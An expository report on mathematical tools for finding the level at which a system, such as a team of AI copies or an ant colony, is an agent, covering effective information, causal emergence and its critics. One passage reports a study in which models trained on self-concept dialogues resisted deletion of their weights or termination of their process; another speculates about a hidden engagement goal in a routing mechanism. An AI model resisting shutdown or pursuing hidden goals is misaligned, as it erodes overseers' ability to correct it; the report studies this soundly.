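# Formal tools for finding the level at which a system is an agent

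## Agents, levels and boundaries

In this report, an agent is something that pursues goals, such as a person or an animal. Researchers increasingly apply the word to AI systems too. Most agents can be described at several levels. A biologist can describe an ant colony as molecules, as ants or as one colony, and an engineer can describe a language model as billions of numbers, as a set of interacting components or as a conversation partner. It is often unclear at which of these levels, if any, the system pursues goals. Researchers in information theory, neuroscience, physics and machine learning have proposed mathematical tools that bear on this question, but the tools do not all measure the same thing.

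In engineering, "agent" has a narrower meaning. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) defines an agent built on a language model as the model plus the software that runs it in a loop, so that it can try something, look at the outcome and adapt. Anyone with access to the code can check whether a system has such a loop, but this doesn't establish whether the system has a goal or which part of it does.

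Suppose that ten copies of one language model work together for a week and produce a working computer program. They have the same weights (the numbers learned in training), but each copy has its own conversation and does its own share of the work. The people who ordered the program had a goal, but did anything on the machine side have one?

Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes one such team, in which 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system. No copy was in charge, and Carlini imposed no process for managing high-level goals. Each copy claimed a task by writing a text file into a shared folder, and usually picked whatever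 problem looked most obvious next. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* documents a similar product, in which named agents split a task and coordinate on a shared message board.

There are at least five candidates for the owner of the goal, and the smallest is a component inside the network. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) ask where the "locus of agency" lies in an AI assistant. They roughly define an agent as something that prefers some futures to others, works out what its actions would lead to, and acts to get the futures it prefers, though they add that no definition is well established. They consider the possibility that the agency lies in a small routing mechanism that chooses which character the network plays. If training rewards keeping users engaged, the router could learn to pick whichever character holds the user's attention. The goal of engagement would then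 belong to the router, even though no character cares about it.

Marks and colleagues also consider the whole model, which might have its own aims and only play the part of the helpful assistant. Or the network might be more like a simulation engine, with all the goals belonging to the character it simulates. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers ties the thing we talk to to a single thread of conversation, rather than to the abstract model or the hardware. On this view, the ten copies would be ten separate agents, or "quasi-agents" in his more careful term.

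Jan Kulveit's essay *The Pando Problem* compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of around 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from one root system. Cutting down one tree leaves the rest standing, so each tree is an individual in one sense, but the whole grove is an individual in another. Kulveit thinks individuality in AI is often closer to this than to the human case, where body, mind and motives are so closely bound together that nobody needs to ask which of them acted.

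The level at which a system counts as an agent matters in practice. *How to Count AIs* points out that when an AI system causes harm, a court must first establish which AI did it, and that even today a "single" agent is often an ensemble of running copies of several models. Safety testing faces a similar difficulty, because quirks that are harmless in one agent might compound into unwanted results in a group, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) warns.

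Asking a model what it is gives weak evidence of where its boundary lies, because the answer is easy to change. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, trained five openly available models on short dialogues about what "I" refers to, with no preferences or intentions in them. Models that learned to identify with their weights rejected a proposal to delete those weights 45 percentage points more often than the untrained models did. Models that learned to identify with their running process rejected its termination 52 points more often. The untrained models almost never counted an identical deployment elsewhere as themselves, whereas those identifying with their weights did so in 70% of responses.

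### Border, grain and goal

Disputes about the ten copies tend to run three questions together.

One question is where the border lies between the variables that belong to the system and those that belong to its surroundings. The team's shared folder could count as part of the team, as a kind of memory, or as part of the environment that the copies work on. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, note that research on biological and informational systems usually takes such borders as given. For AI systems, the obvious criteria conflict. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes two cases. In the first, two copies of a model solve different parts of a maths problem under a joint reward. In the second, two different models take turns in one conversation, and training treats them as a single player. Only the pair of copies is one system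 if the criterion is shared weights, but both pairs are if it is shared reward.

Another question is the grain, or how finely to describe the states of whatever is inside the border. An analyst could record every word the copies produce, or only which tasks they have finished. Meertens, Lee and Deroy (2026) argue in *Just aware enough* that the right scale for evaluating artificial systems has received surprisingly little attention, and that evaluators should not assume it in advance. Their example is a swarm of drones, whose abilities are easy to miss if evaluators test each drone separately.

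Once a system's boundary and level of description are fixed, the remaining question is whether it pursues a goal. The psychologist William James illustrated the difference in 1890, in a passage that appears in Quanta Magazine's *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts*. Iron filings move towards a magnet, and Romeo towards Juliet, in as straight a line as they can. If a wall is in the way, the filings stay pressed against it, while Romeo climbs over. Both are orderly and predictable, but only Romeo reaches the same end by a different route when the direct one is blocked.

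Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A crystal, for example, has a clear boundary and a very good large-scale description, but it has no goals.

### States, partitions and information

Most of the formal tools share a small stock of mathematics, and one copy from the team is enough to introduce it. Suppose the copy is always doing one of four things: planning, writing, testing or fixing. These are its states. A system is a Markov chain if the probabilities for its next state depend only on its present state, and not on how it got there. The transition matrix is the table of those probabilities, with one row for each present state:

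| Now | Planning next | Writing next | Testing next | Fixing next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Writing | 0 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Testing | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |
| Fixing | ½ | ½ | 0 | 0 |

The four states are the micro level, the finest description in use. A coarse-graining is a rule that maps many micro states to one macro state, and the result is a macro level. For a list of states, this amounts to a partition, which puts each state in exactly one group. How predictable the chain looks at the macro level depends on the partition. If the analyst groups planning and writing as "drafting", and testing and fixing as "checking", the copy always alternates between the two groups. If the analyst instead groups planning with testing, and writing with fixing, the copy stays in its current group or switches to the other, each with probability ½.

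Coarse-grainings in science work the same way on a larger scale. *What is emergence, after all?* (Rizi, 2025) gives the example of temperature, which replaces the speeds of all the particles in a gas with one average. Quanta Magazine describes neuroscientist Erik Hoel's example of two linked groups of ten neurons. If six neurons fire in one group, about six will fire in the other, though which six is nearly random. Counting the active neurons reduces the 1,024 possible patterns in each group to 11 possible totals, which are far easier to predict than the patterns.

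A coarse-graining can discard detail instead of averaging it. Albantakis and colleagues simulated a small creature whose "brain" consists of 72 logic gates, most of them grouped into five boxes. At the macro level, the analyst defines the state of a box as the state of its one output gate at every fourth time step and ignores everything else that happens inside.

To compare levels, one needs a way to measure how much the present reveals about the future. The standard unit is the bit. The entropy of a variable X is the average uncertainty about its value,

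H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where the sum runs over the possible values and p(x) is the probability of each. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and four equally likely states have 2 bits. A coin that lands heads three times in four has only about 0.81 bits, because one can usually guess the result. Mutual information is how many bits knowing one variable removes from the uncertainty about another:

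I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X),

where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, once X is known.

In the long run the copy spends a quarter of its time in each of its four states, so the entropy of its next state is 2 bits. Given its present state, two next states are equally likely, which leaves 1 bit of entropy. The mutual information between present and next state is therefore 2 − 1 = 1 bit. Grouping the states into drafting and checking halves the number of states, but the mutual information is still 1 − 0 = 1 bit. With the unhelpful grouping, it is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

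Mutual information measures association, which does not imply causation. Suppose two copies, A and B, both work whenever a test fails, which happens half the time, and otherwise sit idle. Observing one copy tells you exactly what the other is doing, so the mutual information between them is one bit. But starting A by hand, whatever the test result, has no effect on B. In the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation, p(y | x) is the probability of y when one observes x, and p(y | do(x)) is its probability when one sets x from outside. Here the probability that B is working is 1 when one observes A working, and ½ when one starts A by hand.

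Behaviour alone can mislead an observer about whether identical models are coordinating. When Carlini's 16 copies reached the Linux kernel, they all hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes. Someone who recorded only their behaviour would have seen the copies doing the same things at the same time and might have inferred close coordination, when they were getting in each other's way. Carlini solved the problem by having an existing compiler compile a random majority of the files in each test, so that different copies ran into different bugs.

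Albantakis and colleagues define their transition matrix by interventions for a related reason. The matrix has to cover every state that someone could put the system into, including states the system never enters by itself. Setting these states is easy in a simulation but mostly not in a living brain or a company, where analysts have to make do with observation.

Even with a complete transition matrix, the analyst still has to choose how to partition the states. Four states can be partitioned in 15 ways: one keeps every state separate, six merge a single pair, three form two pairs, four merge three states and leave one out, and one merges everything. Three on/off switches have eight joint states, which can be partitioned in 4,140 ways. Adding a fourth switch gives 16 joint states and more than ten billion partitions.

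Choosing a border increases the number of options again. With three switches there are seven possible systems (each switch alone, each pair, and all three), and counting every partition of each one gives 4,191 combinations of border and grain. Ten copies, each either busy or idle, have 1,024 joint states, too many for anyone to list their partitions. An analyst therefore needs a principle for choosing between descriptions, or a shortcut that skips most of the search.

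### Two views of what makes an agent

The principle depends partly on what one thinks agency is, and two views recur throughout the literature.

On one view, agency is a fact about how a system is organised, independent of anyone's description of it. Albantakis and colleagues take this view. They start from the idea that agents have borders, exist at large scales and act on their surroundings, and they look for all three in a system's causal structure. Their measure, Φ, comes from integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness. Φ measures how far the constraints that a system places on itself cannot be reduced to those of its parts, and they take the agent's border and grain to be those at which Φ is highest. Their simulated creature, which catches falling blocks of some sizes and avoids others, has a higher Φ at the macro level than at the level of its gates. Hoel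 holds a similar view about his own theory, causal emergence, which he described to Quanta Magazine as "a way of claiming that your agent description is really real."

On the other view, describing a system in terms of goals is justified if the description predicts well. The best-known version is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Someone who takes this stance towards a chess computer assumes that it wants to win and knows the rules, and so expects it to make moves that help it win. If this predicts the computer's moves efficiently, when tracking its circuits would be hopeless, then the computer really has the goal, in the only sense that Dennett thinks matters. Later researchers have turned the idea into quantitative tests of goal-directedness.

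The views can disagree about an agent's border as well as its goal. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, use Dennett's idea to argue that the characters language models play are real. The philosopher Jonathan Birch had called these characters an illusion, partly because successive replies in one conversation may come from data centres in Vancouver, Virginia and Texas, with only a transcript persisting between them. Keeling and Street reply that the character is a pattern in the exchange between model and user, rather than something inside any one model, and that one needs this pattern to predict how the conversation will go. If they are right, the character's border takes in part of the user's brain, so nobody could find it by inspecting the hardware.

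If prediction is all that counts, the filings seem to be agents too, because "the filings want the magnet" predicts their behaviour quite well. The usual reply is that talk of wanting must predict better than the alternatives, and a simple law of attraction predicts the filings at least as well. If organisation is what counts, it is hard to say which kind of organisation amounts to having a goal. The calculation of Φ, for example, uses only the transition matrix and does not take into account whether the system catches blocks.

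One can also accept the mathematics of levels without accepting that it can be used to discover agents. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Quanta Magazine that he could find little in an essay of Hoel's that the most orthodox reductionist would dispute, since reductionists also accept that people move to higher levels to make predictions. Hoel answers that higher levels provably carry more causal influence than lower ones. How much that proves depends on how causal influence is measured.

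### Five questions for any tool

None of the tools was built for the ten copies, and several were not built with agency in mind. Five questions help show what each tool can contribute.

1. Does it fix a border? Some tools pick out which variables belong together, while others need the analyst to supply the system in advance.
2. Does it fix a grain? A tool may rank every possible macro level, or only check one that somebody has already proposed.
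3. Does it distinguish goal-seeking from other kinds of order? The copy that alternates between drafting and checking is perfectly regular at the macro level, and so is a pendulum.
4. How far does its answer depend on the analyst's choices? These include the variables, the time step, the set of partitions under consideration, and the probabilities given to the states.
5. Can anyone compute it for a real system? A method that has to compare every partition is manageable for eight states and out of the question for a neural network.

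## Effective information and the first theory of causal emergence

One way to choose a level is to score each one and pick the highest. The neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns introduced such a score, effective information (EI), in 2003. Ten years later, Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Tononi used it to compare the micro and macro levels of small systems, in a paper that became the first chapter of Hoel's thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (2016). They found that a macro level can have a higher score than the micro level, and they called the difference causal emergence. The result is surprising because the micro level fixes everything about the macro level.

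The procedure has five steps:

1. Set the system to each of its n micro states equally often, regardless of which states it would visit by itself.
2. Record where it goes one time step later.
3. Compute the mutual information between the state that was set and the state that followed. This is the EI of the micro level.
4. Choose a coarse-graining and set the system to each macro state equally often. To set a macro state, set each micro state in its group equally often and average the effects. Then compute the mutual information between macro states in the same way.
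5. Repeat step 4 for every permitted coarse-graining and pick the level with the highest EI.

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi allow only some coarse-grainings. With two on/off switches, an analyst may group 00, 01 and 10 as "off" and call 11 "on", but may not group 00 with 01 and 10 with 11, because the macro level would still distinguish one switch from the other.

The uniform distribution in step 1 serves the same purpose as randomisation in a medical trial. Hoel (2017) writes in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* that how often someone uses a light switch does not affect the switch's causal connection to the bulb.

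If E is the next state and do(s) means setting the system to state s, then

EI = H(E) − (1/n) Σ H(E | do(s)).

The first term is the uncertainty about the next state when nobody knows which state was set. The second is the average uncertainty that remains once the state is known. Dividing each by log₂ n, the largest value it can take, gives two coefficients between 0 and 1:

determinism = 1 − (1/n) Σ H(E | do(s)) / log₂ n

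degeneracy = 1 − H(E) / log₂ n

Determinism is 1 when every state has a single certain effect. Degeneracy is 0 when all next states are equally likely overall, and 1 when every state leads to the same place. Substituting them into the first formula gives

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n.

Because of the factor log₂ n, systems with more states can have higher EI. A switch that perfectly controls a bulb has an EI of 1 bit, while a dial with 256 settings that perfectly controls 256 levels of brightness has an EI of 8 bits. A macro level always has fewer states than the micro level, so it can have higher EI only if determinism minus degeneracy rises by enough to compensate.

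### A chain with four states

Hoel's 2017 paper describes a four-state system small enough to work through by hand. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to each of those three states with probability ⅓. Once in state 4, it stays there.

Setting the system to each of its four states equally often makes all four next states equally likely, so H(E) is 2 bits. Each of the first three states leaves log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits of uncertainty about the next state, and state 4 leaves none. The average is ¾ × 1.585 ≈ 1.189 bits, so EI is 2 − 1.189 = 0.811 bits.

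We can group states 1, 2 and 3 into a macro state A, and call state 4 B. A always leads to A, and B always leads to B. Setting each half the time gives an EI of 1 − 0 = 1 bit, which is 0.189 bits higher than at the micro level.

Grouping can raise EI even when there is no randomness to hide. Suppose that states 1, 2 and 3 all go to state 1 with certainty, and state 4 again stays put. The next state is state 1 three times in four and state 4 otherwise, so H(E) = 0.811 bits. The starting state fully determines the next one, so EI is again 0.811 bits, and the same grouping again raises it to 1.

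| | Determinism | Degeneracy | log₂ n | EI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random chain, micro level | 0.406 | 0 | 2 | 0.811 |
| Deterministic chain, micro level | 1 | 0.594 | 2 | 0.811 |
| Either chain, macro level | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The systems in the 2013 paper are larger. In one, four noisy AND gates (components that switch on when both of their inputs are on) have an EI of 1.15 bits, and grouping them into two pairs raises it to 1.55. In another, pairing six noiseless AND gates raises EI from 2.43 to 3 bits. The largest gain comes in a system of nine neuron-like elements, where grouping both the elements and the time steps raises EI from 0.59 to 3.51 bits.

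### Macro states as a code

Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi concluded from these numbers that causation happens only at the level where EI is highest. When that is a macro level, they hold that the micro causes contribute nothing. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim had argued that if micro causes are sufficient for everything that happens, macro causes have nothing to add, and counting both would count the same causation twice. Hoel and his colleagues accept that causation happens at only one level, but they use EI to determine which level that is.

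In 2017 Hoel explained the gain with an analogy to communication. The engineer Claude Shannon had shown that a noisy channel has a capacity, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably. Whether a sender reaches that rate depends on how often they use each input. Hoel treats a transition matrix as such a channel, with interventions as inputs and effects as outputs, and treats a macro level as an error-correcting code. Someone who tries to send two bits per step through the random four-state chain, using each state as a separate symbol, will make many errors because the receiver cannot tell states 1, 2 and 3 apart. Someone who uses only the two symbols A and B sends one bit per step without error, which is the most this channel can carry.

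The analogy also shows when causal emergence cannot happen. If the matrix's rows contain the same probabilities in different orders and its columns have equal sums, the uniform distribution is already the best input, and no macro level can have more effective information than the micro level. The same holds if every state leads to its own unique successor. Hoel leaves open whether fundamental physics is like this. He adds that the systems scientists study are open to outside noise, so the method would be useful either way.

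He also applied the theory to agents. His essay "Agent Above, Atom Below" argues that agents, with their intentions and goal-oriented behaviour, can causally emerge from the physics beneath them. According to Quanta Magazine, he thinks the claim "my atoms made me do it" might be provably false.

### Where the extra bits come from

In the four-state chain, A contains three micro states and B contains one. The two levels therefore undergo different experiments, because setting every micro state equally often starts the system in A three-quarters of the time, while setting every macro state equally often starts it there half the time.

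If the macro level uses the weights that the micro experiment implies, ¾ for A and ¼ for B, its mutual information is H(¾, ¼) = 0.811 bits, and the gain disappears. The gain also disappears if the micro level uses the weights of the macro experiment, ⅙ for each of states 1, 2 and 3 and ½ for state 4, because the micro value then rises to 1 bit.

| Weights on A and B | Micro level (bits) | Macro level (bits) |
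|---|---|---|
| ¾ and ¼ | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| ½ and ½ | 1 | 1 |

The micro and macro values are equal within each row. Causal emergence appears only when one compares the micro value from the first row with the macro value from the second.

This is an instance of a general theorem, the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about where they came from. Let X be the micro state that the experimenter sets, Y the micro state that follows, and f the rule that turns micro states into macro states. Since X determines f(X), the information that X carries about Y splits into two parts:

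I(X;Y) = I(f(X);Y) + I(X;Y | f(X)).

The last term is the information about Y that is in the micro state but not in the macro state. It cannot be negative, so replacing X by f(X) cannot add information. The same argument applies to replacing Y by f(Y). So no coarse-graining of any system can score higher than the micro level as long as both levels use the same distribution of interventions.

There can therefore be no gain if all the groups are the same size, because equal weights on the micro states imply equal weights on the macro states. The copy that alternates between drafting and checking has two groups of two, and its EI is 1 bit at both levels. The six AND gates have groups of unequal size, because each pair counts as "on" in only one of its four micro states. Under the micro weights, the three pairs therefore carry 3 × 0.811 = 2.43 bits, exactly the micro value.

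Grouping states unequally can produce a large gain in EI even in a trivial system. If 999 states lead at random to one another and one state always leads to itself, the micro EI is about 0.011 bits, but grouping the 999 states into one macro state gives a macro EI of 1 bit.

### The choice of distribution

Aaronson raised this objection in *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn’t)*, soon after the 2017 paper appeared. He uses a chain in which states 1 to 7 all go to state 1 and state 8 stays where it is. The micro EI is about 0.54 bits and the macro EI is 1 bit. He calls the difference a "normalization issue" and argues that a fair comparison would get the macro distribution by coarse-graining the micro one. He also points out that anyone who knows the micro state can work out the macro state, so knowing the micro state can never make predictions worse.

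Hoel and his colleagues stated openly in their 2013 paper that they impose a uniform distribution separately at each level, and defended this as the way to make EI reflect the causal structure of that level. In 2017 Hoel added that the experimenter's interventions only reveal a structure that already exists, and that nature might sometimes supply inputs that are uniform over macro states. Aaronson replied that nature might equally supply many other distributions.

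Hoel's later answer is stronger. If the weights on macro interventions had to come from the micro level, an experimenter would have to count the atomic arrangements that make up "up" and "down" before working out how well a light switch controls a bulb. No experimenter does this, and the count seems irrelevant to the switch. This is a good reason to use even weights when studying the switch by itself, but it doesn't justify subtracting scores obtained with different weights and treating the difference as a property of the system.

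The most recent defence, *Consilience in Causation* (Comolatti and Hoel, 2025), changes the measure. Comolatti and Hoel tested a dozen measures of causal strength from philosophy, psychology and statistics on simple model systems, using three distributions of interventions: uniform, observed (how often the system visits each state by itself) and local (only states similar to the actual one). They found cases of causal emergence with every measure. They accept that mutual information calculated from the observed distribution cannot be higher at a macro level, but deny that it measures causation. Their counterexample is a ring of gates that each copy their neighbour. If all the gates are in the same state, nothing ever changes and the mutual information is zero, although each gate is controlling the next.

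The example is a good argument against relying on observed frequencies, but Aaronson asks only that the two levels share a distribution, which could be the uniform distribution over micro states.

The data processing argument does not apply to some of the other measures. One, due to the philosopher Ellery Eells, is the probability of an effect given its cause, minus its probability given any other cause. In the random four-state chain, with even weights on the micro states, state 1 causes state 1 with a strength of ⅓ − 2/9 = 1/9. A causes A with a strength of 1 − 0 = 1, whatever the weights. The macro strength is higher because the effect can be any of three successors, while the micro effect is one exact state. Reductionists have no reason to deny this gain, since an effect that includes more states is easier to produce reliably.

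Comolatti and Hoel acknowledge that the uniform distribution also has problems. Suppose a friend promises to water your plant but forgets, and the plant dies. If all possible interventions count equally, the Queen of England caused the death as much as your friend did, since she could have watered it too. Comolatti and Hoel now favour local interventions. *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), which presents Hoel's revised theory, lists the reliance on EI among the outstanding problems of the first version.

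### Ambiguous interventions

In *Causal Emergence*, Eberhardt and Lee (2022) object to the averaging in step 4, first because it allows macro interventions with ambiguous effects. The standard example is total cholesterol, the sum of one type that raises the risk of heart disease and another that lowers it. Raising total cholesterol is not a well-defined intervention, because the outcome depends on which type goes up. Hoel's rule gives a definite answer by averaging over the micro interventions with equal weights, but nothing in the system justifies those weights.

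A small change to the deterministic four-state chain shows that the problem can affect even the level that EI selects. Suppose state 3 goes to state 4 one time in ten, and otherwise to state 1 as before. The micro EI is 0.73 bits, and the best grouping is still A = {1,2,3} and B = {4}, with 0.89 bits. The probability of moving from A to B is zero if someone sets the system to A by putting it in state 1 or 2, and 10% if they put it in state 3. The macro model gives 3.3%, which is wrong in all three cases.

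Their second complaint is that abstraction and marginalisation (here, skipping over intermediate time steps) do not commute. Coarse-graining first and then running the model for two steps can give a different answer from running the micro system for two steps and then coarse-graining. In the modified chain, the macro model gives a 6.6% chance of going from A to B within two steps. Running the micro system for two steps and averaging afterwards gives 3.3%. The results differ because the micro system has left state 3 for good after the first step, while the macro model spreads the probability evenly over A again at every step.

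Reviewers of Eberhardt and Lee's paper disagreed about how much the ambiguity matters. In the published reviews, one calls the uniform distribution arbitrary but sees nothing intrinsically wrong with a method that looks only at total causal power and ignores what the macro variables mean. Another considers the mixing of unlike causes a serious fault, because a causal model assumes that a cause has the same effect however someone brings it about.

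Comolatti and Hoel point to a partial remedy, which is to check that a candidate macro level behaves over time as the micro level does. Earlier work on causal emergence included this check, and it would reject {1,2,3} in the modified chain. But maximising EI does not include it, so the analyst has to add it as a separate requirement, which then prevents the macro model from giving wrong answers where EI alone would not.

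### Causal powers or better explanations

In *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, the philosopher Joe Dewhurst (2020) accepts Hoel's calculations but asks what follows from them. Dewhurst notes that EI relies on an interventionist account of causation, in which a cause is something one can manipulate to change something else. This account describes how scientists explain things and was not meant to establish that higher levels have causal powers of their own, which is what many people hope for from emergence.

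Every intervention on a macro state is also an intervention on some micro state. Philosophers call such interventions "fat-handed" because they change two things at once. So even if EI measures powers, it is hard to see how the macro level could have gained any, since the micro level has undergone the same change. In Dewhurst's view, only our description of the system has changed.

Hoel would say that the macro cause replaces the micro one, so there is no double counting. That reply depends on EI being the right way to decide which level is the cause, and the comparison of EI values depends on the change of weights. Hoel's more cautious statements are closer to Dewhurst's position. In 2017 Hoel wrote that his theory does not contradict other theories in which truly novel laws appear at higher levels, and Dewhurst takes this as a sign that Hoel might settle for emergent explanations.

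Dewhurst thinks Hoel's macro levels would still be worth having. He compares them to what Dennett calls real patterns, regularities that let someone describe and predict a system more efficiently than they could with a full list of its details. EI could then help identify useful descriptions. Causal emergence would then join the intentional stance among the theories that justify a description by its usefulness, although Hoel presented it as showing that agents are real in a stronger sense.

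### What the best level reveals about agency

Maximising EI picks out a grain, if one accepts the weights, but it is much less help in finding a system's border. The EI of two non-interacting systems taken together is the sum of their separate values, so ten unrelated copies with 1 bit each have 10 bits together. An analyst who chose borders by maximising EI would therefore keep adding unrelated systems. The 2017 version lets the analyst leave noisy states or components out of the macro model, but only once the system's border has been set. To compare different subsets of a system, Hoel's thesis uses Φ, the measure from integrated information theory, instead of EI.

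The method is also difficult to apply to real systems. The 2013 paper says that measuring EI at every level is not feasible for complex physical or biological systems, and suggests comparing a few candidate levels, such as single neurons, groups of neurons and brain regions. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (2023), a survey of the field, notes that the calculation requires knowing both the micro dynamics and the coarse-graining, and that researchers who can only observe a system often know neither.

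EI does not measure whether a system has goals. For example, the random four-state chain could describe a coin in one of two sealed boxes, where the first box has three compartments and someone keeps shaking it. The best macro description is which box the coin is in, but neither the coin nor the boxes have goals.

Goal-seeking can lower a system's EI. In William James's example, Romeo reaches Juliet from many starting points, by whatever route is open. If the analyst's states include Romeo's position, many states in the transition matrix lead to the same one. This is degeneracy, and it lowers EI. In the extreme case, a system that reaches its goal in one step from every state has an EI of zero at every level, because no intervention changes where it ends up.

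Hoel recognized that purpose needed separate treatment. In an online discussion of "Agent Above, Atom Below", he wrote that he had lacked the space for a more formal definition of purposeful causal relationships, and he sketched one with a thought experiment. Romeo's brain has a certain causal structure in isolation, but new causal paths may appear between its states when the brain is back in the world, where its outputs affect its later inputs. Hoel suggested that the size of this change could serve as the definition. But he also remarked that connecting a simple neural network's outputs to its inputs might have mathematically the same effect. That connection alone does not give the network a goal.

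## Causal emergence 2.0 and the search over all scales

Maximising EI picks out one level and treats the others as having no causal role. Hoel came to see this as a fault. Engineers describe a computer as circuits, as machine code or as an operating system, and a theory that keeps only one of these levels misses how the others contribute. His revised theory appeared as a preprint in 2025 and in the journal *Patterns* in January 2026. *Quantifying emergent complexity* (Hoel, 2026) replaces EI with a score that does not grow with the number of states, and then divides the causal contribution among many levels.

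### Sufficiency and necessity

The theory starts from two quantities that Hoel calls causal primitives. The sufficiency of a cause c for an effect e is P(e | c), the probability that e follows c. The necessity of c for e is 1 − P(e | not c), where "not c" means that the system started in a state other than c. Comolatti and Hoel had found some version of these two quantities in nearly all the measures of causation they compared. Eells's measure, for example, is sufficiency plus necessity minus 1.

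The copy that is always planning, writing, testing or fixing moves from planning to testing half the time, so planning is sufficient for testing to degree ½. Of the other three states, only writing can lead to testing, and it also does so half the time. With those three states weighted equally, the probability of moving to testing from a state other than planning is ⅓ × ½ = ⅙, so planning is necessary for testing to degree 1 − ⅙ = ⅚.

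Determinism extends sufficiency to a whole set of possible effects. Specificity, which is 1 minus degeneracy, does the same for necessity. Hoel combines them into one score, CP (for "causal primitives"):

CP = determinism + specificity − 1.

This equals determinism minus degeneracy, so CP is EI divided by log₂ n. CP ranges from 0 to 1. The copy has a determinism of ½ and a specificity of 1, so its CP is ½.

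### Credit along a path

To divide the credit, Hoel follows a path from the micro level upwards, merging groups of states step by step. Each level receives the amount by which it raises CP over the level before. For the copy, one such path is:

| Level | States | CP | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning, writing, testing, fixing | 4 | 0.50 | |
| Drafting, testing, fixing | 3 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| Drafting, checking | 2 | 1.00 | 0.42 |

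The total gain, here 0.50, is the degree of causal emergence. The copy showed no causal emergence under the first theory, because its EI is 1 bit at both the top and the bottom of this table.

Hoel admits only macro levels that are consistent with the micro level. The supplement to *Causal Emergence 2.0* describes a test that starts the system in each possible state, follows it for five steps, and rejects the macro level if its predictions differ at all from those of the micro level. Hoel treats consistency as a minimum requirement, since a consistent macro level may still add nothing to the causation. The path ends at the consistent level with the highest CP, or at the most detailed one if several tie.

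His main example has eight states. Each of the first four leads to a different one of those four. The other four lead only to one another and all have the same transition probabilities. Merging these last four into a single macro state raises CP from 0.66 at the micro level to 1, and further merging doesn't increase it.

Hoel also measures how widely the gains are spread. If pᵢ is the share of the total gain that comes from step i, then

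emergent complexity = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

This is zero when one step provides the whole gain, and log₂ L when L steps contribute equally. The copy's two steps contribute 16% and 84%, which gives 0.63 bits out of a possible 1. Hoel compares two eight-state systems that both end in two groups of four. In the first, the members of each group are interchangeable, and the emergent complexity is 1.67 bits. In the second, one member of each group behaves differently from the other three, and it is 2.56 bits. He calls systems like the first "top-heavy", because the last merger contributes most.

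Emergent complexity probably does not always detect real intermediate structure. In the chain that rises from 0.66 to 1, the only natural group is the four interchangeable states. But a path has to merge two of them first, then add the third, then the fourth, with gains of 0.09, 0.11 and 0.13. The emergent complexity is 1.57 bits, almost the maximum for three steps, even though the two intermediate groupings are arbitrary.

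### All partitions at once

The credit also depends on which path the analyst takes. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) remove this choice by considering every partition. They compare each level with all the finer levels whose states could be merged to produce it, and credit it only with its gain over the best of them. They call the levels with a positive gain the emergent hierarchy.

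The copy has 15 partitions. For the one that merges everything, the formula divides by zero. Of the remaining 14, four contribute:

- the micro level, with 0.50
- drafting as one state, with testing and fixing separate, with 0.08
- checking as one state, with planning and writing separate, with 0.08
- drafting and checking, with 0.42

Merging planning with testing instead lowers CP to 0.21, so the contribution of that level is zero. The contributions add up to 1.08, more than the highest CP any level can have. Jansma and Hoel acknowledge that the sum need not match the maximum, so the contributions are not strictly shares of a fixed total.

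Causal emergence 2.0 separates sensible groupings from poor ones in small systems. In its smallest example, one state is a source, two form a cycle and two are sinks where the system ends up. Only five of the 52 partitions survive, and the one that separates source, cycle and sinks contributes most. In a six-state system with a CP of 0.63, one grouping into three macro states lowers the CP to 0.13, while another, which pairs the states appropriately, raises it to 0.84.

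When there are several routes through the hierarchy, Jansma and Hoel calculate emergent complexity from both the average entropy over the routes and how unequal the contributions are among levels with the same number of states. They grew networks of 40 states in which new states attach preferentially to well-connected ones. The contributions cluster near the micro level when this preference is weak and move towards the top when it is strong. Complexity is highest near the boundary between the two regimes. Jansma and Hoel also built systems with 877 possible partitions in which only a single macro level contributes.

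Jansma and Hoel include levels that fail the consistency test, whereas Hoel's solo paper excludes them. They report that applying the test made no significant difference to their results, but do not show the data.

### What dividing by size does

Jansma and Hoel write that earlier mathematical criticisms no longer apply, and that the existence of emergence no longer depends on how the analyst weights the interventions. The definitions allow a direct check. If C is the state that the experimenter sets and E the state that follows, then

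CP = [1 − H(E|C) / log₂ n] + H(E) / log₂ n − 1

= [H(E) − H(E|C)] / log₂ n

= I(C;E) / log₂ n.

CP is therefore mutual information divided by its largest possible value, whatever the weights. The data processing inequality still applies to the numerator, so grouping cannot increase the mutual information if both levels use matching weights. Any rise in CP must then come from the smaller divisor.

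The random four-state chain from the previous section shows the effect. With weights of ¼ on each micro state, and the matching ¾ and ¼ on the macro states A and B:

| Level | Information (bits) | log₂ n | CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 0.811 | 2 | 0.41 |
| Macro | 0.811 | 1 | 0.81 |

CP doubles while the information stays the same. Giving A and B equal weights instead raises CP further, to 1. Critics of the first theory had already questioned this last part of the gain.

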